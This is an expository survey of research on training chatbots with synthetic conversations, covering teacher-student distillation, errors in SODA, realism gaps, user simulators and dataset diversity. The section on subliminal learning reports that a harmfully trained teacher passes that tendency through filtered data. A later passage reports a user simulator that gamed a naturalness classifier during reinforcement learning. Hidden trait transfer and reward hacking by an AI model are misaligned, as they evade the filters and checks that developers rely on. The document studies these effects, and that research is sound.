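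Most judges preferred the original turn to the student model's in 68% of 25 DailyDialog passages, and preferred the student's in 8%. COSMO's replies had beaten DailyDialog's human replies on the same kind of text. When Ebert and colleagues prompted Claude 4 Sonnet to do the task without training it, judges preferred its version in 32% of cases and the original in 28%.

The result doesn't contradict COSMO's, because the student was a third the size of the smaller COSMO and a turn that has to fit between two others is harder to write than a free reply. Training helped somewhat. GPT-4o rated how well each model preserved the purpose of the missing turn, from 1 to 5, and gave the trained Llama 1.80 and a prompted Llama of the same size 1.41. Claude received 2.95, which suggests why a developer might now prompt a large model instead of training a small one.

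### Traits that pass through filtered data

A student can also acquire habits that nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises their experiment. A prompt told a model that it loved owls, and the model then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait. A student trained on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another experiment, a teacher trained to behave harmfully also passed on that tendency through numbers.

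Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to conversation. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes. A judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and the student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, was trained on the rest. When the teacher's prompt said it loved dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points relative to a student with a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for wolves and elephants, while preference for owls did not change significantly.

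The meaning of the sentences hardly mattered. When a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A content-based filter would have no basis for removing those sentences.

Some traits pass from teacher to student more easily than others. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a stronger effect for politicians than for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, Qwen named him in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% after training on neutral numbers. But students named three animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Students can also shift towards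 related traits, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so testing only for the teacher's exact preference can miss part of the effect.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that a teacher can pass a trait to a student that started from different weights, although starting from the same weights makes a large difference. Cloud and colleagues had found little transfer between unrelated models, which suggested that shared starting weights were necessary. Tang and colleagues trained small models on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal and counted the runs in which the student liked that animal more than every comparison student did.

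| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
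| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians hide some large effects. In one run with different starting weights and data order, the gain was 61 points.

To find what carried the trait, Tang and colleagues also counted how often the biased teacher used each number, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, the random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so a slight preference for certain numbers was apparently enough to carry much of the trait. In the OLMo models, only 5% to 36% of the effect remained, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter there. The equivalent in a conversation might be a slight preference for certain words.

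Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on how many additional weights LoRA trained, and that it disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

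Tang and colleagues got the effect while updating all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. The effect's sensitivity to the prompt limits it and also makes it harder to test for. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen students, each trained on numbers generated by its predecessor. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first-generation students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift toward the teachers. They chose two of the three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

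None of these experiments trained a student model on social dialogue. COSMO was trained on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 but started from T5, and hidden transfer is usually weak between different models. The risk is greater when developers train a model on its own conversations. Broad subject matter may also raise the risk, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a wide range of meanings.

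Most of the teacher model's habits are visible in the conversations it generates, so the student model can learn them without any hidden signal. For example, if GPT-3.5 keeps ending its dialogues with thanks for the talk, the student can learn to do the same from the text.

### Permission to use a teacher's text

The choice of teacher also depends on what its provider allows. West and colleagues obtained OpenAI's permission to release the text GPT-3 had generated for them. OpenAI's 2023 terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, though whether a small research chatbot competes with ChatGPT is debatable.

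Kim and colleagues planned to release SODA and COSMO under a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse with attribution. The teacher model's provider may have separate terms for how its output is used. Developers who want to sell a student model therefore have to check the dataset's licence, the provider's terms and the licence of the model they start from.

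## Errors that survive filtering and differences from real talk

Judges preferred SODA's machine-written conversations to human-written ones on nearly every criterion. Kim and colleagues compared 300 SODA dialogues with 300 each from DailyDialog and BlendedSkillTalk. Judges preferred SODA to both by a significant margin on natural flow, topic consistency, speaker consistency, specificity and overall quality. On the sixth criterion, how much replies depend on earlier turns, they clearly preferred SODA to DailyDialog, but the difference between SODA and BlendedSkillTalk was not significant.

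The human dialogues were textbook exercises and crowdworkers' chats, while each SODA conversation starts from a situation that gives the speakers something specific to discuss. This difference makes the result for naturalness, which Kim and colleagues called surprising, easier to understand.

People in the test preferred SODA to these two corpora. This doesn't establish that SODA resembles everyday talk, because the test included no recordings of real conversations and the judges chose the better dialogue rather than the more realistic one. A transcript of two old friends talking, with half-finished sentences and references that nobody else understands, would probably lose such a comparison. A conversation can also win despite containing a serious mistake.

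### Contradictions and lapses of common sense

Mendonça and colleagues checked 100 dialogues from SODA for mistakes and compared the results with an earlier analysis of four chatbots from before 2022. A response can have several mistakes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | SODA | Older chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Coherence | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
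| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |
| Fluency | 0% | 1% |
| Other | 6% | 13% |

GPT-3.5 wrote almost no irrelevant replies, but its coherence faults were about as common as those of the older chatbots. The comparison is rough because the older chatbots were talking to people and the researchers had to convert the labels from another scheme. The result for fluency is more certain. In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) report a separate test in which three experts read 100 SODA dialogues and found no fluency faults.

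Half of the contradictions were between a speaker's own statements, and the other half were between a speaker and their partner. In the published example of a self-contradiction, Yasmine fears she can't match her current pay but then calls it low. Even this example is debatable, because a badly paid person can still worry about finding something worse.

Other dialogues contain clearer errors. In one, someone asks Meriah for a baseball, then asks again and says please, and she replies that people can't just take things without asking first. In another, a hair stylist suggests starting with a short cut because they can always go longer if the client changes their mind.

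Mendonça and colleagues point out that a person would probably object to a mistake like Meriah's, whereas SODA's speakers may carry on without objecting. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of each conversation in a single pass, so there was no second party to notice the mistake. A student model trained on such dialogues sees few examples of speakers objecting to each other's mistakes.

### GPT-4's labels for 10,000 dialogues

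To extend the audit, Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4 list the faults in each response and then score it from 1 to 5. The resulting dataset, Soda-Eval, covers 122,648 responses in 10,000 dialogues. The researchers chose the longest dialogues in SODA's test set because they expected these to contain more contradictions, so the results don't represent SODA as a whole.

GPT-4 classified 74.6% of the responses as free of faults. It labeled 6.9% as incoherent and 6.5% as lacking engagement, mostly because they were vague or unhelpful. The coherence fault rate is half that of the manual audit, even though longer dialogues should contain more such faults, so GPT-4 may have missed many.

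The test with three experts is another reason to suspect this. GPT-4's coherence scores for whole dialogues correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the experts' judgements, depending on the prompt. For common sense, the correlation was 0.34 to 0.43. Soda-Eval's prompt may work better because it covers one response at a time and requires an explanation before the score.

Three people checked each of 200 responses, and on average they agreed with 86% of GPT-4's verdicts. Their agreement with one another was only fair to moderate (kappa = 0.359). Agreement with GPT-4 also varied widely by type of fault. Majorities upheld all of its few complaints about fluency and antisocial behaviour, but only 77% of those about coherence, 73% of those about common sense and 61% of those about repetition. The annotators saw GPT-4's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

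In another experiment, five people scored 100 responses and could revise their scores after seeing GPT-4's list of faults. Most revisions lowered the score. Either the list drew attention to faults they had overlooked, or they deferred to GPT-4. If people overlook contradictions when scoring a single response, the judges who preferred SODA probably overlooked some too.

Even a low error rate per response affects many dialogues. Soda-Eval has about 12 scored responses per dialogue. When Mendonça and colleagues gave each dialogue the score of its lowest-rated response, most dialogues got a 2.

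Cost helps explain why such faults remain. At GPT-4's price of about 0.94 cents per response, checking SODA's 11 million utterances would have cost roughly $100,000, more than twice as much as generating the conversations.

### Cyberbullying chats

A conversation can be free of mistakes and still differ from the way people talk. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compares synthetic cyberbullying with ten group chats, totaling 2,192 messages, in which teenagers played assigned roles but wrote freely. In one scenario, a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet performance.

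GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama-3.3-70B each generated 40 chats from the same scenarios. All three reproduced the broad structure of the human chats. Each role sent a similar share of the messages, and bullies issued more commands and accusations than victims did, but the details were much less accurate.

| Measure | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies' messages that were humorous | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
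| Humorous messages from the victim's supporters | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Apologies or defences from the victim's supporters | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |
| Excerpts that raters recognised as cyberbullying | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Realism (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.04 | 4.36 |

The victim's friends sometimes joked in the teenagers' chats, but in the synthetic ones they did little except defend the victim. The models also varied in how much their bullies swore. Grok-2's bullies used 37.6 swear words per 100 words, compared with 8.7 for the teenagers. Llama-3.3's came close to the teenagers' rate, at 8.9, while GPT-4o's hardly swore, although the prompt allowed it.

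No model reproduced how hostility changed over the course of a chat either. Toxicity in the teenagers' chats started high, peaked again around the middle and then declined. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 followed this pattern loosely, with correlations of about 0.5, and toxicity in Grok-2's chats tended to move in the opposite direction.

Yet the three raters found Llama-3.3's chats almost exactly as realistic as the teenagers'. They read excerpts of 20 messages and gave nearly everything a 4 or 5. A reader of one excerpt can't easily tell that supporters defend the victim far too often, because each defence is plausible. The same limitation applies to SODA's naturalness scores.

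Ten human chats are a small sample, and one of the four scenarios has only 130 messages. A GPT model identified the humour and the defences, so some of the differences could come from its labelling mistakes.

### Emotional changes in counselling conversations

Conversations written by newer models also differ from real ones. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) compared 240 synthetic conversations, generated from profiles in a US health survey, with HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a person going through a difficult period, and GPT-5.4 played a general chatbot.

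The total amount of personal information matched almost exactly. GPT-5.4 could infer an average of 9.03 out of 21 personal attributes from a synthetic conversation and 9.11 from a real one. But the attributes were different:

| What the conversation revealed | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| How depressed the person was | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Education | 28% | 60% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |

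Wang and colleagues suggest that real clients reveal such details in passing, for example when they mention their family or work. The simulated clients talked only about their symptoms.

The researchers also used a dictionary that scores words for pleasantness, emotional intensity and sense of control. They averaged the scores for each of the client's turns, then measured how much these averages varied during the conversation. Average intensity was about the same in the real and synthetic conversations, but it varied far less in the synthetic ones, even though the prompt had told Claude that its mood shifts during the conversation. Based on the reported effect size, intensity would vary more in a randomly chosen real conversation than in a randomly chosen synthetic one about 96% of the time.

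Some of this difference probably comes from turn length. Real clients spoke in shorter turns, and an average over fewer words varies more. "I hate it" gets an extreme score, while a long turn usually contains enough neutral words to dilute a strong one. The two groups also had different listeners, since HOPE's clients were talking to a human counsellor.

The simulated clients used more phrases such as "maybe" and "I guess", despite an instruction in the prompt not to qualify feelings. Instructions alone evidently don't fully determine how a model's character talks.

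### Less conflict in group chats

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* compared chatroom conversations between agents with assigned roles, run on eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models, with crowdworkers' conversations in PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. The models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than the crowdworkers, and their messages were more positive.

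The models also stayed closer to the opening topic. Consecutive messages were more similar in meaning than in the human chats, and keywords from the first few turns stayed prominent for longer. In one example, the first message mentions a park, and the agents go on talking about picnics and relaxing there.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, wrote messages that were more like people's. The sentiment of messages from OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from that of the human conversations in Topical-Chat. In a test with up to 32 speakers, messages from the small Llama 3.1 model became more positive as the group grew beyond five.

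The human chats all had two speakers, so they are a poor match for the larger groups of agents. However, the models were also more positive than the humans when only two agents were talking. Crowdworkers have little reason to argue with a stranger, so a comparison with families or colleagues might show an even bigger gap.

Such gaps are hard to correct for because they differ between models. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compared simulated disputes between buyers and sellers with human ones. Of the four models, Gemini came closest to the vocabulary of the human disputes on one group of word categories and was furthest from it on another.

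### Do speakers adapt to each other?

People often adjust their language to the person they are talking to. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* tested whether the complexity of two speakers' sentences becomes more similar during a conversation, using five human corpora and a large collection of chats between people and chatbots. A model wrote only one side of the chatbot conversations, so the results apply only indirectly to SODA.

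The researchers divided each conversation into eight phases and measured complexity in four ways, including the average distance between grammatically linked words. A conversation counted as converging if the gap between the speakers was smaller in the last phase than in the first and had shrunk at least twice in between. They then shuffled the turns to see how often this would happen by chance.

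Convergence was strongest when one person explained a board game to another. On a combined measure of sentence length and structure, 76% of these conversations converged, compared with 48% after shuffling. For English chats with a chatbot, the figures were 41% and 47%, so there was no sign of convergence.

The evidence from everyday talk is weaker. CANDOR's video chats converged on only one of the four measures, by 46.4% to 44.7%, a difference short of the usual threshold for significance. A different method, which can detect when one speaker's longer sentences match the other's deeper ones, reversed the pattern, finding convergence in the chatbot conversations but in only one of the five human corpora.

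The same study trained a classifier that used sentence complexity to tell chatbot conversations from human ones with 96% accuracy. But the human conversations were transcribed speech from CANDOR and the chatbot conversations were typed, so the classifier may have learned to tell speech from typing as much as humans from chatbots.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that, in eight languages, models matched their users' vocabulary more than people match one another's. Users adapted to a model about as much as they would to a person.

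### Why the conversations differ

Contradictions and excessive politeness probably have different causes. PLACES also contained contradictions and swapped roles, even though its generator, OPT-30B, had no training as an assistant. Having one model write both sides of the conversation is a likelier cause of these errors than assistant training.

Politeness is more likely to come from assistant training. Developers train chat models on people's choices between two answers. The group-chat study found that, in two datasets of such choices, the preferred answers were more positive and closer in meaning to the prompt. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results. When the same model writes both speakers, each agreeable line also becomes context for another agreeable line.

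Filters can make synthetic conversations even tidier. Toxicity filters and rules against repetition remove some realistic exchanges, and a critic that checks for contradictions may reject a conversation because it contains a misunderstanding. Interruptions are usually missing before filtering begins, because the format makes speakers take turns.

None of these studies measured how much filtering adds to the gap, but filtering can't explain all of it. Wang and colleagues had 240 profiles and 240 conversations, so apparently no conversations were filtered out and the steady emotions in their data came from generation.

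Developers can restore some of the disfluency of real speech afterwards. *DuplexGen* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model rewrites written dialogues in a spoken style. The rewritten user lines contained fillers such as "um" about as often as Switchboard's telephone calls, but fewer repetitions. The researchers accepted the lower rate of repetitions because too many disfluencies would have distracted from their main subject, the timing of turns. Adding fillers doesn't change the content of a conversation, so speakers who always agree will still do so.

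### Models trained to write as users do

A more thorough remedy is to train a model on what people write. Prompting an assistant to play the user is still the most common approach, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), and its simplest version needs no human data.

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on real ChatGPT users' messages and tested it on conversations from PRISM, a separate dataset. Its perplexity on the users' messages was 7.4, compared with 20.8 for a Llama assistant with 1 billion parameters prompted to play the user and 36.3 for one with 8 billion. This fits their finding that better assistants make worse simulated users. Prompted assistants also rarely end a conversation, so the researchers trained UserLM-8b to generate a special token when the user would have left.

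But UserLM-8b sometimes left before it had said what it wanted. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many conversations and training favours those with a higher reward. The reward for a conversation was:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

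- **Quality** is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise.
- **Coverage** is the share of the user's detailed goals that the messages mention.
- **Naturalness** is 1 if a classifier thinks a person wrote the messages, and 0 otherwise.
- **Termination** is 0.2 for ending after all the goals have come up, −0.2 for ending too soon, and 0 for not ending.

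A natural-sounding conversation that mentions four of five goals and then ends too soon gets a reward of 1 × (0.8 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.6. If the simulator also repeats a message word for word, the reward is 0.

The simulator is given only a general version of the goals, so it can't get full coverage by paraphrasing its instructions. The classifier also needs regular retraining. When Gul and colleagues left it fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. They therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on real conversations and the simulator's latest ones.

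The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, passed the naturalness test in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the prompted assistants. It also mentioned 88.0% of the goals, the highest share of any simulator. 46.2% of its conversations met all the requirements for quality, coverage, naturalness and a proper ending, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

This is a large improvement, but more than half of the conversations failed. The naturalness test was also lenient, since a conversation passed if it fooled any one of three automatic detectors. Still, 28.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations fooled none of them.

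*HumanLM* (2026) presents a method in which a model first describes the user's state, such as their beliefs and emotions, and then writes a reply that fits it. On data from 26,000 users, this improved the match with real responses by an average of 16.3% over the best alternative, as scored by a language model. The method might make the emotions in synthetic conversations less flat, but the benchmark measures how well the model simulates particular users' responses, not how emotions change between two friends.

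A user model trained on chatbot logs learns how people write to chatbots, which differs from how they write to other people. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people's messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal than their messages to chatbots, and 5.3% more grammatical. To write both sides of a conversation between people who know each other, the model would need examples of such conversations, which are scarce.

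## Loss of variety across a whole dataset

A dataset can contain a million good conversations and still be narrow. In SODA, Madeleine's talk with her coach and Yamir's talk with Lily are both fine, but they follow the same pattern. If most of the dataset followed it, a student model would learn little about arguing, gossiping or changing the subject. Judges who read one or two dialogues at a time can't detect this repetition, nor can a filter that scores each conversation separately.

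### What word-level measures miss

SODA's high MTLD score is an average over single dialogues, so it would not detect even exact copies of a dialogue. Calculating Distinct-n over all the text at once would detect the copies, but not conversations that repeat a plot in different words. For example, a conversation that opens with "My boss keeps piling work on me" could have the same plot as one that opens with "Our coach has doubled the training sessions", though the two lines have no words in common.

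In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models with a reward for quality alone, then sampled several answers to each prompt. They used a classifier to count how many answers differed in meaning, and Distinct-4 to measure the variety of their wording.

| Model | Answers with different meanings | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|
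| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.28 → 2.08 | 93.9% → 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2.95 → 2.31 | 91.7% → 94.6% |

The number of different answers from the smaller model fell by more than 60%, while Distinct-4 barely changed. For the larger model, one measure rose and the other fell.

Counting topics measures variety more directly. Jandaghi and colleagues sorted the subjects of their conversations into a tree, with broad topics at the top and narrower ones below. Synthetic-Persona-Chat was as varied as PersonaChat in its broad topics but slightly less varied in the narrower ones. Two datasets can both include conversations about pets, for example, while one covers fewer subjects within that topic. Even a full tree doesn't record how people talk about a topic. Synthetic-Persona-Chat probably differs most in this respect, given how badly a model trained on it predicted human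 conversations.

Another corpus-level measure is the effective number of kinds:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of items of kind i. Four equally common kinds give 4. If one kind makes up 85% of the data and three others 5% each, the result is only 1.8. Schaeffer and colleagues applied this measure to the metaphors for time that they had collected from 15 models. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

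They also found that measures based on embeddings can exaggerate an improvement in variety. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the number of dimensions across which the embeddings varied from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

We can't tell from these numbers how much variety a dataset should have. People also compare time to a river, for example. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written and left them out.

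### Comparing two mixes of behaviour

*Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) presents GroupPersona, a method for generating conversations between users and assistants. The goal is a synthetic dataset with the same mix of user behaviour as a reference corpus, a property called corpus-level match. A dataset can lack this property even if every user in it is believable, for example if too few of them give up.

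They measure the mismatch with Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two mixes P and Q, it compares each with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Identical mixes score 0, and mixes with nothing in common score 1. In this invented example, the behaviour is what users do after an unhelpful reply:

| Behaviour | Reference (P) | Synthetic (Q) | Average (M) |
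|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Try once or twice more | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Try at least three more times | 20% | 10% | 15% |

The first sum is 0.120 and the second is 0.141, so the divergence, which is half their total, is about 0.131. It arises because the dataset has too many moderately patient users, not because any single synthetic conversation is flawed.

Liu and colleagues calculate the divergence for 12 attributes, including the user's goal, politeness, persistence and reaction to misunderstandings, and average the results. Because the calculation treats each attribute separately, it can miss wrong combinations. Suppose half of the reference users are polite and write long messages, while the other half are impolite and write short ones. If the polite half of a synthetic dataset wrote the short messages and the impolite half wrote the long ones, its divergence would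 still be 0 on both attributes. A dataset could also match on every attribute even if its conversations repeated the same few stories, so a good match doesn't guarantee variety.

### The four stages of GroupPersona

1. **Label the reference dialogues.** A language model gives each dialogue one value for each of the 12 attributes. The program separately records the number of turns and the length of the messages.
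2. **Find groups of users.** Some labels follow from others. People who issue commands to get a task done usually write short messages, for example, so the label "short" adds little. The program looks for such rules, a language model rejects those that seem to be coincidences, and the program sets the predictable labels aside. It then takes the most common combination of remaining labels and groups it with every dialogue that overlaps enough, repeating this until it has assigned them all.
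3. **Write a profile for each group.** The profile contains up to four defining labels, some other common habits, and the usual length and number of turns.
4. **Generate the conversations.** The program chooses each group as often as it occurs in the reference data. One model receives the group's profile and the start of a source conversation, and plays the user. Another plays the assistant and sees only the conversation.

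In the second stage, the overlap between two dialogues is the number of labels they share divided by the total number of distinct labels across both. It must be at least 0.5 for them to be grouped together. For example, "command, task-focused, direct, one topic" and "command, task-focused, polite, one topic" share three of five labels, so their overlap is 0.6 and they can be in the same group. The method found between 73 and 104 groups in each reference corpus of 1,000 training dialogues.

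### Did the mix improve?

The tests used four reference corpora, two from service dialogues and conversations about Wikipedia articles and two from Reddit discussions. The table shows the average divergence and the quality scores that a language model gave the conversations on eight criteria. The last column gives the average distance from the reference scores.

| Method | Behaviour divergence | Quality score | Distance from reference quality |
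|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.026 | 6.92 | 0 |
| GroupPersona | 0.177 | 7.45 | 0.63 |
| FaithfulPersona | 0.234 | 8.07 | 1.15 |
| ConceptPersona | 0.235 | 8.31 | 1.39 |
| DiaSynth | 0.239 | 8.69 | 1.77 |
| AutoPAL | 0.240 | 5.03 | 1.89 |
| PersonaLens | 0.253 | 8.49 | 1.57 |
| Interlocutor | 0.258 | 5.44 | 1.49 |
| Few-shot prompting | 0.319 | 6.01 | 0.91 |

GroupPersona reduced the divergence by 24.4% relative to the strongest baseline, FaithfulPersona. FaithfulPersona adapts Jandaghi and colleagues' method, using Claude Sonnet 4 to write a persona and check its consistency. It doesn't reproduce their rounds of competing conversations, so its score is weak evidence about Synthetic-Persona-Chat itself. Few-shot prompting, with four random training conversations as examples, did worst.

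GroupPersona clearly beat the best alternative on two of the four corpora, one from each source. It did somewhat better on a third and tied on the fourth, a Reddit corpus, at a divergence of 0.156. The overall ranking held when DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 3 labelled the conversations instead of Claude, and GroupPersona's average divergence was still more than 20% lower than ConceptPersona's.

GroupPersona also had an advantage over the baselines because it was given the frequency of each group in the training data. But the frequencies weren't enough by themselves. With random groups in place of the discovered ones, the divergence rose to 0.245, worse than FaithfulPersona's. Removing the information about length and number of turns raised it almost as much, to 0.243. Some of the behaviour labels depend on length (a "short" user typically writes six words or fewer per message), so part of the method's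 success comes from specifying how much to write.

The remaining gap is large. On average, GroupPersona's conversations differed from their target slightly more than the service and Reddit corpora, two quite different sources, differed from each other (0.15 to 0.16). Two samples of the same reference corpus differ by about 0.026. The targets are also partly artificial, since Claude had rewritten the dialogues in two of the four corpora to vary their wording and style.

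### When a high quality score is a warning

Five of the eight methods produced conversations that scored higher than the reference data, which Liu and colleagues treat as a possible fault. The reference data include users who wander off topic, answer in three words or abandon the task, and quality judges give such conversations lower scores. A generator that leaves these users out will therefore score higher even though it represents the population less accurately. Keeping only the highest-scoring conversations would make the data even less representative. The same caution applies to the judges' preference for SODA over human-written dialogues.

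A dataset can also score close to the reference in quality without matching it well. Few-shot prompting came closer than any other baseline but had the worst mix of behaviour. Its average score was lower than the reference, so its conversations may have had different faults from those of real users.

### Using several models and several angles

One remedy is to have several models write the dataset, as DeepDialogue did with nine, but the similarity between models limits how much this can help. In the "Artificial Hivemind" study, Jiang and colleagues found that two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They also took the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers to each prompt and found that, on average, about eight models had written them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number would be 1 if the models' ideas didn't overlap and about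 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight lies between the two, so a second model should add some variety, but less than it would if its ideas didn't overlap with the first model's.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy on YouTube comments in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*. They used 35 models from nine providers and about 7,500 videos, with human comments from 2018 and 2019, before machine-written comments were common. They compared four ways of generating comments for a video:

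- One model writes all the comments.
- One model writes them, but each has an assigned aspect, such as a technical comparison or a joke for fans.
- Up to about 15 models write comments without assigned aspects.
- The same number of models write comments, each with its own aspect.

Human comments were the most varied on every group of measures. For meaning and wording, assigning aspects increased variety more than adding models did, and combining the two was only slightly better than assigning aspects to one model. For social features such as humour, sarcasm and emotion, adding models produced the widest spread among the synthetic comments, but assigning aspects brought the mix of features closer to that of human comments. Changing one model's sampling settings made no significant difference.

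The aspects came from clusters of the human comments, so those versions were based partly on what people had written. But the gap between human and synthetic comments was about the same when a language model invented the aspects for newer videos.

In small sets, the synthetic comments were sometimes as varied as the human ones or more so. Variety fell for both as the sets grew, but faster for the synthetic comments. A sample of ten comments, which is what the study's human raters saw for each video, can therefore look as varied as human writing even when the full set is less varied. The same could happen with synthetic conversations, where researchers usually show judges a few hundred out of thousands or millions.

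More variety didn't necessarily make the comments much better as training data. Classifiers trained to recognise emotions on each of the four synthetic versions had F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.64 on human comments. The classifier trained on human comments scored 0.64, and adding synthetic comments to its training data raised this to 0.66.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for several answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the lack of variety to the human ratings used to train chat models. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, raters tended to find the answer with the more predictable text more helpful.

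Their analysis shows how a small preference for typical text can have a large effect. For answers that are equally good, training changes the original model's probabilities as follows:

trained probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its original state. Any such preference makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose Tom could laugh about the ladder, ask whether Priya is hurt or get annoyed, with original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 3, these become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Tom now gets annoyed a quarter as often, although nobody judged that reply to be worse.

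A language model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for several jokes with their probabilities, a method called verbalized sampling, gives the most typical set of jokes, which can cover much of the model's original range. In a test with poems, the model scored 45.4% for diversity before it was trained on human preferences. After that training, it scored 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

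They also tested the method in dialogue, using PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and various models played the other person, with a persona taken from a real participant. At each of its turns, the model playing the other person wrote several possible replies with probabilities, and the program picked one at random, either with equal chances or weighted by those probabilities.

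With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were closer to the human ones than with ordinary prompting, and some simulated people resisted or changed their minds. GPT-4.1 using this method matched a small Llama model trained on 739 of the real conversations. The replies also had more varied words and meanings, but their language was still more complex than people's.

The benefits can extend to a student model. Zhang and colleagues had two teacher models write 1,000 maths questions with each method and trained three small models on them. The small models' average accuracy was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, which were repetitive, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested in lists of five and to 36.1% with verbalized sampling. Variants of verbalized sampling reached up to 37.5%. No comparable experiment trained a chatbot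 on the simulated conversations.

Some of the benefit comes from asking for several answers together. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling, so asking for probabilities as well added little for jokes. It helped more with poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and a version that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2%.

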